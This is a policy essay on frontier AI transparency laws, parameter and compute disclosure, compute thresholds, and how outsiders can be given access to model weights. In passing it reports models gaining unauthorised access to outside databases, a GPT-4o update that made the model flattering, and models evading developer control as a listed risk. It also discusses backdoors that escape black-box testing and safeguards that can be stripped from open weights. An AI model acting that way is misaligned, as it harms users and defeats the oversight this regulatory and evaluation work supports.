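California's SB 53 instead addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with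 heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis for the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" compared with an earlier, broader bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed.

The public document that comes closest to a model specification is the transparency report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires one before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer has to include seven things:

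- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on using it

Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their safety framework. They can put this information in a system card. The statute does not require them to disclose a parameter count or describe the training. The two lenders with opposite models could publish the same seven answers if they were subject to the law.

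The report doesn't have to state the training compute either, though compute decides whether the law applies. A developer just below 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to report anything, and officials would need another source to check its count. The EU addresses this more directly by requiring providers to notify regulators when they reach the EU's threshold.

A change to a model's training can trigger a new report, but the report need not describe the change. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, yet that report needs only the same entries as the old one. For example, if a developer used reinforcement learning to make a model much better at finding security flaws, and treated the change as substantial, readers would get a summary of the new risk assessment's results. They might not learn what the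 developer had done to the model or which earlier version to compare it with.

SB 53 mentions weights mainly as something to protect. Large developers must publish their cybersecurity practices for keeping insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights". The word "unreleased" leaves developers free to publish weights. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Under that clause, a developer would not have to report a theft of weights if nobody was killed or injured.

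SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full version for five years. If the legislature later required the report to include a parameter count, closed developers would very likely try to use this clause to leave it out. They might redact a parameter range, like the EU's, less often.

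New York copied most of California's requirements. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to use the same compute and revenue thresholds, seven entries and wording on unreleased weights. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), is marked as effective from 1 January 2027. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk topic, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

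New York also requires large frontier developers to file a "disclosure statement" with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the statute doesn't list any information about the model. However, the office may prescribe the form and require further information. It may also consider new rules on reporting or publication where these would help safety and transparency. Regulators could therefore ask for a record of training modifications without a new statute. It would be harder to justify asking for a parameter count on safety grounds.

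Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as California's law. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists reports before the release of new or substantially modified models, summaries of risk assessments, and a published framework that includes cybersecurity. It doesn't mention parameter counts, and the act probably doesn't require them, given how closely it follows the other two laws.

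The main difference is that Illinois also requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state to do so. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts a year later.

These laws omit parameter counts, which matters little because the states chose compute as their threshold. They also omit any description of training changes, which is more serious because a risk assessment applies to a particular version of a model. Readers who do not know what has changed since that version cannot judge whether the results still hold.

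### The first year of SB 53, and rules elsewhere

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. That finding gives the state a clearer stated purpose to defend in court than it has for AB 2013, its law on training data.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and 12 other writers, examines how the state should put the law into practice. It explains that officials have to choose between acting early on poor evidence and acting too late, so the law lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies some means of checking it. In the year after the law passed, the risks became less hypothetical as models found and exploited previously unknown software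 flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

The report treats several basic choices as still open in November 2026, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also argues that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the Office of Emergency Services. The report focuses more on tests and incidents than on model specifications, which suits a law about catastrophic risk. But the level of detail in the frameworks directly affects disclosure of training modifications, because each company uses its framework to say how large a change must be before it publishes a new report.

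SB 53 influenced the New York and Illinois laws, and the Carnegie paper suggests that California's experience could also inform federal policy. New York's office may let developers meet the state's incident-reporting requirement by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, if they send the state copies of their reports.

China requires AI providers to disclose information when regulators inspect them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. During an inspection, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data, and the mechanisms of its algorithms. It must also give inspectors the technical help they need, and they must keep trade secrets confidential. The Measures do not mention parameter counts or weights, although a regulator could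 plausibly ask about both as part of how an algorithm works. As with the EU's form, the information goes to officials and not to the public.

### How transparent developers are in practice

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have measured public disclosure since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and scored 13 on their flagship models. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index. The team gathered information on the other six, using an AI agent to help find documents that people had missed and checking its findings by hand. Companies could clarify their practices before the team settled the scores.

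Several indicators cover the subject of disclosure laws directly. The team checks whether a developer has:

- released the weights
- stated all of the model's basic properties, including its size
- named the models it was derived from
- described every stage of development and the objective of each
- published a change log and a policy on versions
- said whether it serves customers a quantised model, meaning one with weights rounded to fewer digits

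A developer can satisfy the indicator on objectives by clearly describing "the nature of this update to the model" for each stage. A drafter could put that phrase in a statute with little change, and it would require more disclosure than any item in SB 53's transparency report.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index itself. The team rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. It also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49. But Wan and colleagues also found that some developers had become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its training compute, which it had published the year before. The share of contacted companies that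 agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary of the results, lists six companies that scored nothing on information about the model itself: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They may still have disclosed some of it. The indicator for basic properties covers the kinds of input and output, the size, the components and the architecture, and a developer has to disclose all of them to get the point. A company that says its model reads text and images but keeps the size secret scores the same as one that discloses nothing. The six companies also missed the other three indicators in the group, which cover a detailed description of the model's architecture, the models it was derived from, and the time and compute needed to run it.

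Large American developers have not always withheld this information. OpenAI gave GPT-3's parameter count, 175 billion, when it introduced the model in 2020. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. The report disclosed only that GPT-4 was a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, trained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned with human feedback. That description would be enough for the EU form's 20 words on architecture, but would answer its question about training in little detail.

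In 2026, whether developers disclose a model's size still depends largely on whether they release its weights. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, so developers of open-weight models have little reason to hide the number. Some put it in the model's name, as Meta did with Llama 3.1-405B. The report on Instella-MoE gives both the total and the active parameters. No law in the table above requires the developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic, to publish the model's parameter count.

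Developers that release a model's weights do not always disclose how they trained it. The five companies with open-weight flagships scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, account for much of the difference. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, lower than several closed developers. Anyone can examine and measure DeepSeek's V4 model, but outsiders cannot inspect its training data or code. Closed developers sometimes describe a training modification in detail. OpenAI did so for an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, after users had noticed the problem.

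Disclosure seems to depend at least as much on who a company's customers are as on how it releases its models. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. Business customers can demand documents before they sign a contract, which may explain the pattern, but the sample is small. Amazon also focuses on businesses, but it scored zero on model information. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so some of the differences reflect how much effort companies put into answering.

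The Index has changed what companies publish. In 2024 the team began asking companies for reports instead of relying on what was already public, and each company released new information on more than 16 indicators on average. Some developers disclosed their training compute for the first time. Wan and colleagues trace parts of the EU's transparency rules and a bill in Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, to the Index's 2023 edition. A voluntary questionnaire can evidently get companies that want to look open to disclose a good deal, but it had much less effect on xAI and Midjourney, which submitted no reports in 2025 and came last.

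It is too early to tell whether the EU's rules will raise these scores. Signatories of the code did slightly better than other companies, but mostly on topics such as usage policies, and the code was only months old when the Index came out. The Index also counts only public information, so a company gets no credit for a form it fills in for the AI Office. Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the transparency chapter, which commits them to recording the parameter count, to two significant figures, of any general-purpose model they have put on the EU market since August 2025, unless an exemption applies. If a legislature required them to publish that number, they could hardly object to the work involved, and the dispute would be about whether it is a trade secret.

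## Stating a parameter count and reading one

A model's weights are stored as tables of numbers, and a developer gets the parameter count by adding up the sizes of the tables. Someone who knows only the model's main dimensions can come close with a formula. Nearly all language models are transformers, and for a standard one the count is

N ≈ 12·L·d² + V·d

N is the number of parameters and L is the number of layers. The width, d, is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token as it passes through the layers. V is the vocabulary size, the number of different tokens the model can read and write.

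The first term counts the parameters in the layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part consists of four d × d tables of numbers, so it has 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part expands each token's d numbers to 4d and shrinks them back to d, which takes two tables of 4d² parameters each. Together the two parts have 12d² parameters, so the model's L layers have 12Ld². The second term counts the parameters in the embedding table, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The formula leaves out biases and a few other small items.

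OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of 50,257:

- Layers: 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.95 billion
- Embedding table: 50,257 × 12,288 ≈ 0.62 billion
- Total: about 174.6 billion

OpenAI's published figure, 175 billion, is the same number rounded to the nearest billion.

### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many feed-forward parts, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. The formula above does not fit such a model, and a single parameter count is not enough to describe its size.

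Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released as a preview in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 experts, four of which process each token, and one shared expert that processes every token. About 50 billion parameters are active per token. If the 128 experts are all the same size, these figures imply that each has about 8 billion parameters across all the layers.

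Suppose a law requires developers to report "the number of parameters" and lets them answer with one of the size bands in the EU's documentation form. Mistral could choose among three bands:

| What the developer counts | Number | Band |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 1.05 trillion | Above 1 trillion |
| Active parameters, without the embedding and output layers | 49 billion | 15 to 50 billion |
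| Active parameters, with the embedding and output layers | 52 billion | 50 to 100 billion |

Mistral has published both active parameter counts. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, the documentation page for the October preview, gives 49 billion, while the November version of the page (Mistral AI, 2026) gives 52 billion. Neither version specifies which parameters it counts, so a reader comparing them might think Mistral had enlarged the model. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that the higher figure includes the embedding and output layers.

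The form avoids most of this trouble by asking for the "total number of parameters". Annex XII of the AI Act asks only for the "number of parameters", so a rule that copied the annex without the form would be ambiguous too.

### What the wording has to settle

A requirement should cover both the total and the active parameter count, because readers need them for different purposes. It should also define which parts of the model belong in each.

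The embedding and output layers are the usual source of disagreement. The output layer scores every token in the vocabulary, which takes a table as large as the embedding table, and some models use one table for both. *Ministral 3 14B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, notes that the smallest Ministral 3 model shares the table while the two larger ones have separate tables. In the formula, separate tables turn V·d into 2·V·d. For GPT-3's dimensions that would add less than half a percent. The difference is larger for a model with 12 layers, a width of 768 and the same vocabulary, like OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, which has about 85 million parameters in its layers and 39 million in its embedding table. The developer of such a model could report 85 million parameters by leaving out the tables, 124 million by counting one shared table, or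 162 million by counting two separate tables.

Counts of active parameters can also differ for the same model. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives 6 billion active parameters out of 119 billion, or 8 billion "including embedding and output layers", and vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* gives 6.5 billion.

Models that read images also have a vision encoder, which converts a picture into a form the language model can use. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists a language model with 673 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, and a vision encoder with 2.5 billion. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives 41 billion active parameters, roughly the sum of the 39 billion and the encoder's 2.5 billion. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives 22 billion, which may be an error because no way of counting the listed parts produces that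 number. Unless the rule defined how to count parameters, an inspector could not tell an error from a different method of counting.

The EU form requires developers to give the parameter count to at least two significant figures. At that precision, 174.6 billion rounds to 170 billion, but someone who starts from the published figure of 175 billion, which is already rounded, would probably write 180 billion. A rule can prevent this discrepancy by requiring developers to round only once, from the exact count.

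The other sense is how many bits the developer uses to store each weight. Mistral offers Large 3 in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, all with the same number of parameters. The 4-bit file is roughly a quarter the size of the 16-bit one, and its coarser rounding may change some answers. A parameter count can't show which version a customer is using, so the filing needs a separate entry for the storage format.

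One product name can also cover several models. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced models with 3, 8, 14 and 675 billion parameters under that name, so a question about the size of "Mistral 3" has four correct answers. The problem is less obvious with Large 4, whose October preview has the same name and total count as the weights released on 29 October but uses different weights. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that security specialists and other selected partners would also get a version with fewer moderation restrictions and stronger cybersecurity abilities. A chat service may also send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. The rule should therefore require a count for each set of weights a product uses.

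A filing that settles all of this can still be short. For Large 4 it might contain:

- the exact version, such as the weights released on 29 October 2026
- the total count, 1.05 trillion, and whether that includes the 1.6-billion-parameter vision encoder
- the active count, 49 billion without the embedding and output layers and 52 billion with them
- the number of bits per weight in each version that customers can use

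### What a reader can work out from a count

The total parameter count gives the minimum memory needed to hold the model. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, Large 4 needs about 2.1 terabytes. At 8 bits it needs half as much, and at 4 bits about 525 gigabytes. Actual files are larger. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* puts the 4-bit file at about 610 gigabytes, and a version that outsiders compressed to 1 bit takes up 233 gigabytes rather than the calculated 131. Developers often keep sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, which probably explains much of the difference. For example, vLLM's guide to Small 4 lists the output layer and the vision components at 16 bits and the rest at 8. The computer also needs working memory for the conversation, and this grows as the conversation gets longer.

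The active parameter count doesn't show how much memory a model needs, because the next token may use any of the experts, so all of them normally have to stay loaded. Small 4 does less arithmetic per token than the dense 14-billion-parameter Ministral, but Mistral AI lists a minimum of two NVIDIA H200 processors for Small 4, while one is enough for Ministral. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* draws the same distinction between Large 3, which needs several processors, and the dense models, which can run on one.

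The active parameter count is the right one for estimating running cost. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Large 4 therefore needs about 100 billion operations per token, whereas a dense model with the same total parameter count would need about 2.1 trillion. Prices follow the active count only loosely. Large 4 has 6.5 times as many active parameters as Small 4, including the embedding and output layers, but Mistral charges about 4.7 times as much for input and 3.5 times as much for output.

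A reader who also knows D, the number of tokens the developer trained on, can estimate the training compute:

C ≈ 6·N·D

Here N is the number of active parameters. Two of the six operations come from running the model forward to make a prediction, and the other four from working backwards to find how each parameter should change. D includes repeats, so a developer that trains on its data twice must count every token twice.

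OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on about 5.7 trillion tokens before post-training, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴. Olmo has less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters, but its training took more than three times as much computation.

Whether a reader uses Large 4's total or active parameter count could change which rules they think apply. With 52 billion active parameters, the model would cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 32 trillion tokens. Someone who mistakenly used the total count would calculate 1.6 trillion tokens, far fewer than Olmo's developers used, and would conclude that Large 4 was almost certainly over the threshold. news.at notes that Mistral's documents do not show how the model is classified.

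The EU form makes this mistake easier because it has no entry for active parameters. The European Commission asks developers to give the AI Office the total parameter count, the amount of training data and the training compute. An official could use the first two to check the third, but only for a dense model. For Large 4, the resulting compute estimate would be about 20 times too high. Adding a line for active parameters to the form would fix this.

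The estimate is also less reliable for reinforcement learning. Generating the practice answers takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and the developer may discard many of the answers. SB 53 counts this computation towards its threshold, but a filing that gives only the pretraining tokens will leave it out.

### What a count does not reveal

When developers use similar data and methods, models with more parameters usually perform better. But parameter count is a poor guide to how models from different developers or years compare in what they can do.

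LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5*, a page on a third-party comparison site, describes a dense model with 128 billion parameters that Mistral released in April 2026. Medium 3.5 scored 39 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one score. LabIndex calls this Mistral's highest score up to then, so Medium 3.5 must have beaten Mistral's Large 3, which has five times as many parameters in total. But Medium 3.5 has more active parameters, 128 billion compared with 41 billion for Large 3. The result is therefore evidence against using the total count to measure ability, but not against using the active count.

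Large 4 gives a cleaner test because its total parameter count stayed at 1.05 trillion. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Both scores come from Mistral's own announcement, which labels the preview's score as self-reported, so the exact gain may be off. Still, a 13-point change is large, and the parameter count in a filing would not have changed.

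The same announcement includes scores on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests whether models can find and repair security flaws. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 36%, and GLM-5.3 Flash scored 50%. Developers usually give the name "Flash" to a smaller and cheaper model, although Mistral's chart does not include sizes. Large 4 did not rank first either, despite having over a trillion parameters. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview scored 38 on the general Intelligence Index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. That ranking is weaker evidence about size, since some of those models may be larger than Mistral's.

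Developers have also learned to get more from each operation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives similar totals for the two, about 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, but Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

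Developers can also improve answers by using more computation when the model responds. Each token of reasoning a model writes before its answer requires another pass through the active parameters. Large 4 has low, medium and high reasoning modes, all on the same weights. It performs about 5 × 10¹³ operations to answer a question directly in 500 tokens, and about 40 times as many if it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Models also differ in how many tokens they use. Mistral AI reports that Large 4 nearly equalled GLM-5.3 on an index of coding tasks while using 47% fewer tokens per task.

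The EU form partly covers this, because the version for officials must include the computation used for a standard task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. For Large 4, that would be about 10¹⁶ operations. But reasoning modes differ most in how many tokens they generate, and fixing the number of tokens leaves that difference out. A more useful entry would give the average number of tokens per completed task in each mode.

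### Size and compute as regulatory thresholds

Laws on advanced AI must define which models they cover. A threshold based on parameter count is easy to check, and a developer knows the count before training begins, so it can tell in advance whether a model will be covered. The AI Act gives size a minor role, as one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

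Model size works badly as the main test for deciding which models a rule covers. A threshold of 500 billion total parameters would cover Mistral Large 3 but not Medium 3.5, which scored higher. A threshold of 100 billion active parameters would cover Medium 3.5 but miss Large 4. Developers could also stay below either threshold by training a smaller model for longer.

Training compute is less subject to that last problem because it reflects the amount of training as well as the model's size. By the formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations, the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model, after training on about 17 trillion tokens, while a model of GPT-3's size reaches it after about 95 billion.

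The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can forecast compute while planning a training run, so regulators can decide which models to scrutinize before anyone can test them. Heim and Koessler make this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is a good first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look because it is measurable and broadly related to capability, but they don't think compute alone should determine what a developer must do about a model's risks. A high compute threshold also exempts most startups.

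The best argument against a fixed compute threshold is that it misses increasingly capable models over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in a little over two years. A model with abilities that once took 10²⁶ operations could then be trained with 10²⁵ and fall outside the American state laws. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for such thresholds to work as their supporters hope. Large 4's three weeks of extra training and its reasoning modes support this argument, since they show that developers and users can get better results without a much larger training run.

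Supporters can reply that new abilities tend to appear first in the most expensive models, so a threshold near the frontier would let regulators examine each ability before cheaper models acquire it. This is a fair reason to use compute to decide which models to examine first, but it doesn't justify exempting the cheaper models that follow, which may have the same abilities and come from developers with fewer safeguards.

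A compute threshold therefore works best as a trigger for notifying a regulator and testing the model, combined with a power to cover smaller models and a fixed date for revising the threshold. The EU already has the trigger and the power to cover smaller models, but SB 53 covers no model below its threshold, however capable.

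## Giving others access to the weights

A developer can let outsiders examine a model without publishing its weights or even letting them leave its servers. The table lists the main arrangements, starting with those that expose the weights least.

| Arrangement | What the recipient can do | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and read outputs | The developer's staff time and computing | Testers never try the input that would reveal the problem |
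| Remote inspection on the developer's machines | Read values inside the model and train a copy that stays on the server | An interface that the developer has to build and guard | The answers give away trade secrets, or the developer withdraws access |
| Inspection in a secure facility | The same, and read confidential records on site | Rooms, escorts, staff screening and travel | Few people can take part, and they remember what they saw |
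| A copy held by a regulator or auditor | Run any test at any time without the developer | Processors, specialists and strong security | Someone steals the copy |
| Public release | Run, inspect, alter and pass on the model | The developer's control over its product | Someone misuses the model and nobody can recall it |

### Examining a model without holding the file

Customers of a chat service already have black-box access, but it is a poor basis for a test. The product's filters hide what the model itself can do, and request limits may keep the sample too small. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several things a developer can add without showing testers the model's internals, including a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the model's full written reasoning, and a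 way to switch off the filters. These help a tester tell whether a model is unable to answer a dangerous question or is refusing to.

Queries can show that a problem exists, but they are bad at ruling one out. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. The results also depend on how skilfully the tester writes prompts. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger.

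Remote inspection solves part of this. If the developer's server returns the probability of each token, the tester can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the dangerous answer and get the figure of one in 10,000 without waiting for the answer to appear. Charnock and colleagues class this as "grey-box" access, along with reading some of the model's internal activity and fine-tuning the model on the tester's own data. Fine-tuning shows more reliably what a determined user could get the model to do. White-box access adds all the internal activity and the gradients, which are used in training to calculate how to change each weight.

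The tester can work through an interface that returns results but not the weights file, so the weights can stay on the developer's servers. The term "white-box" does not guarantee this arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as access to the weights, architecture and internal activity, so a contract that promises it should specify whether the tester may copy anything.

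Detailed answers can reveal secrets even when the weights file stays with the developer. A tester may be able to calculate the model's width (d in the formula for the parameter count) from token probabilities. A skilled tester with access to gradients and internal activity might reconstruct parts of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can keep these risks manageable with confidentiality agreements, activity logs and accounts that expire automatically, since other industries use such measures routinely. This is an argument by analogy, and there is little experience with AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes grey-box and white-box access as highly limited so far, and outside access in general as dependent on the developer's discretion.

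A secure facility suits material that a developer would never send over a network, such as detailed training records. Examiners work in a supervised room, without their own devices. This shuts out most academics, who cannot spend weeks on site. An examiner who visits several developers may also unintentionally carry techniques from one to another. Engineers are working on a substitute called a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where an outsider can run an approved test without seeing the data. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues expect such tools will have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

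### Handing over a copy

A regulator with its own copy of the weights does not have to rely on the developer to keep the service running. It can hide its test questions from the developer and repeat a test years later on a version that the developer has retired. But it has to run the model itself, and a file the size of Mistral Large 4's, about 2.1 terabytes, requires a cluster of expensive processors and specialists to operate it.

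The greater drawback is the security risk. Each copy gives thieves another target, and they need to steal only one. If five organisations each hold a copy, and each has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5%. Meta meant the weights of its first LLaMA model only for approved researchers, but the weights leaked online in March 2023. A study of weight security by the American research institute RAND (2024) cites that leak and one of a Mistral model in January 2024 as evidence that the danger is real.

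A developer can give a regulator much of the benefit of a copy of the weights without handing one over. It can promise to keep the tested version available and unchanged for as long as the regulator needs it, and not to record the test questions. The regulator still has to trust the developer to keep those promises, but a statute can penalize breaking them.

### Why a release is permanent

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot make them private again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, treats this irreversibility as one of the defining features of open-weight models. After a release, the developer cannot see who runs the model, block a user or find all the copies. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but if it had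 published the updated weights, anyone who preferred that version could have kept it.

Supporters of open models often compare them with open-source software, whose users also hold copies that nobody can recall. Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that the comparison fails once someone discovers a flaw. If a researcher finds a security hole in a program that runs websites, programmers can usually close it by changing a few lines, and an update service delivers the new version. Site owners want the update because the hole endangers their own sites, and each installation leaves attackers with fewer targets.

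Now suppose the researcher finds a way of phrasing questions that gets a fully transparent language model to help make a weapon. The developer has published the weights, data and training code, but none of them contains a faulty line to correct. The developer can fine-tune the model to refuse, or train it to forget the subject, but these methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw better. The only way to be certain of removing it is to retrain the model from scratch, which for the larger Olmo 3 model would take about another seven weeks before post-training starts. The new model might still produce other unsafe answers, because it composes new text each time.

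Delivering the repair is just as hard. No established service sends updates to downloaded models, and a new version may not work for users who have fine-tuned the old one. Someone planning to make a weapon has no reason to install the repair. The public is no safer if everyone else installs it, because the likely victims are not the model's users.

Releasing weights publicly also weakens coordinated disclosure, one of the customs that make openness work in software. Under this custom, which Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, researchers report a flaw privately and publish it after a delay that gives the developer time to fix it. When anyone can download the model, the delay achieves less because the fix will never reach every copy.

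Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Users sometimes weaken these safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled group could remove the safeguards once and publish the result, so most people who want an unsafe version would not have to make one. The largest models are harder to misuse this way because altering and running them takes a lot of hardware and expertise.

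The most durable protection so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist later tampering much better than models that developers corrected after training, and perform no worse on unrelated tasks. But filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, and researchers do not yet know which data produce which abilities.

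A developer therefore has to do its safety testing before release, on the assumption that someone will tamper with the model. It can also release the model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more users got access over the internet, and Z.ai published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Releasing in stages gives the developer several chances to stop before it publishes the weights, but it cannot withdraw them afterwards.

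### The case for release

Public release also has benefits that no other arrangement fully provides, most clearly for independent research. Experiments on fine-tuned models, such as the one that blocked a pattern of internal activity, depended on freely available weights. A developer could offer similar access to its closed model, but it would choose the researchers and could refuse a project likely to embarrass it. With open weights, even a graduate student can study whatever seems important without asking permission.

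Open weights also make tests repeatable. A team that publishes a result on a downloaded model can give the file's hash, so that another team can run the same test on identical weights ten years later. A company can change or retire a closed model within months, and then nobody can check the original finding. Repeating the training would also require the data and code.

The main economic argument for open weights is competition. A startup that adapts DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 or Mistral Large 4 does not have to pay for pretraining, and it can run the model itself or choose among several companies to run it. Tse and colleagues add that hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can keep that data on their own premises, and that local developers can improve a model in languages that large companies neglect. They also cite NVIDIA, whose Open Secure AI Alliance dates from July 2026, for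 the argument that open models help network defenders. Defenders can adapt the models to their own systems and use them without waiting for a supplier's approval.

Relying on a single supplier became a practical concern in 2026, when the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Zingg and colleagues cite this as an example of how suddenly users can lose access to a closed model. A foreign ministry running Mistral Large 4 on its own computers would not have had this worry. It would still need the computers, though, and its model would gradually fall behind newer ones, since having open weights does not give a country the ability to build the next model.

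A further argument comes from computer security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system, and security specialists have since come to distrust designs that depend on secrecy. Hall and colleagues find useful parallels for AI, chiefly that outside scrutiny exposes mistakes the designers missed. They also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code becomes safer only if people actually study it and developers fix the problems this uncovers.

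This is the weakest of the arguments when applied to weights. Outsiders can review a model's training code as they would any other program, but they cannot find flaws in its weights by reading billions of numbers. Kerckhoffs was also concerned with protecting messages from an enemy who had the machine, whereas the concern with a dangerous model is that an enemy will obtain the model itself.

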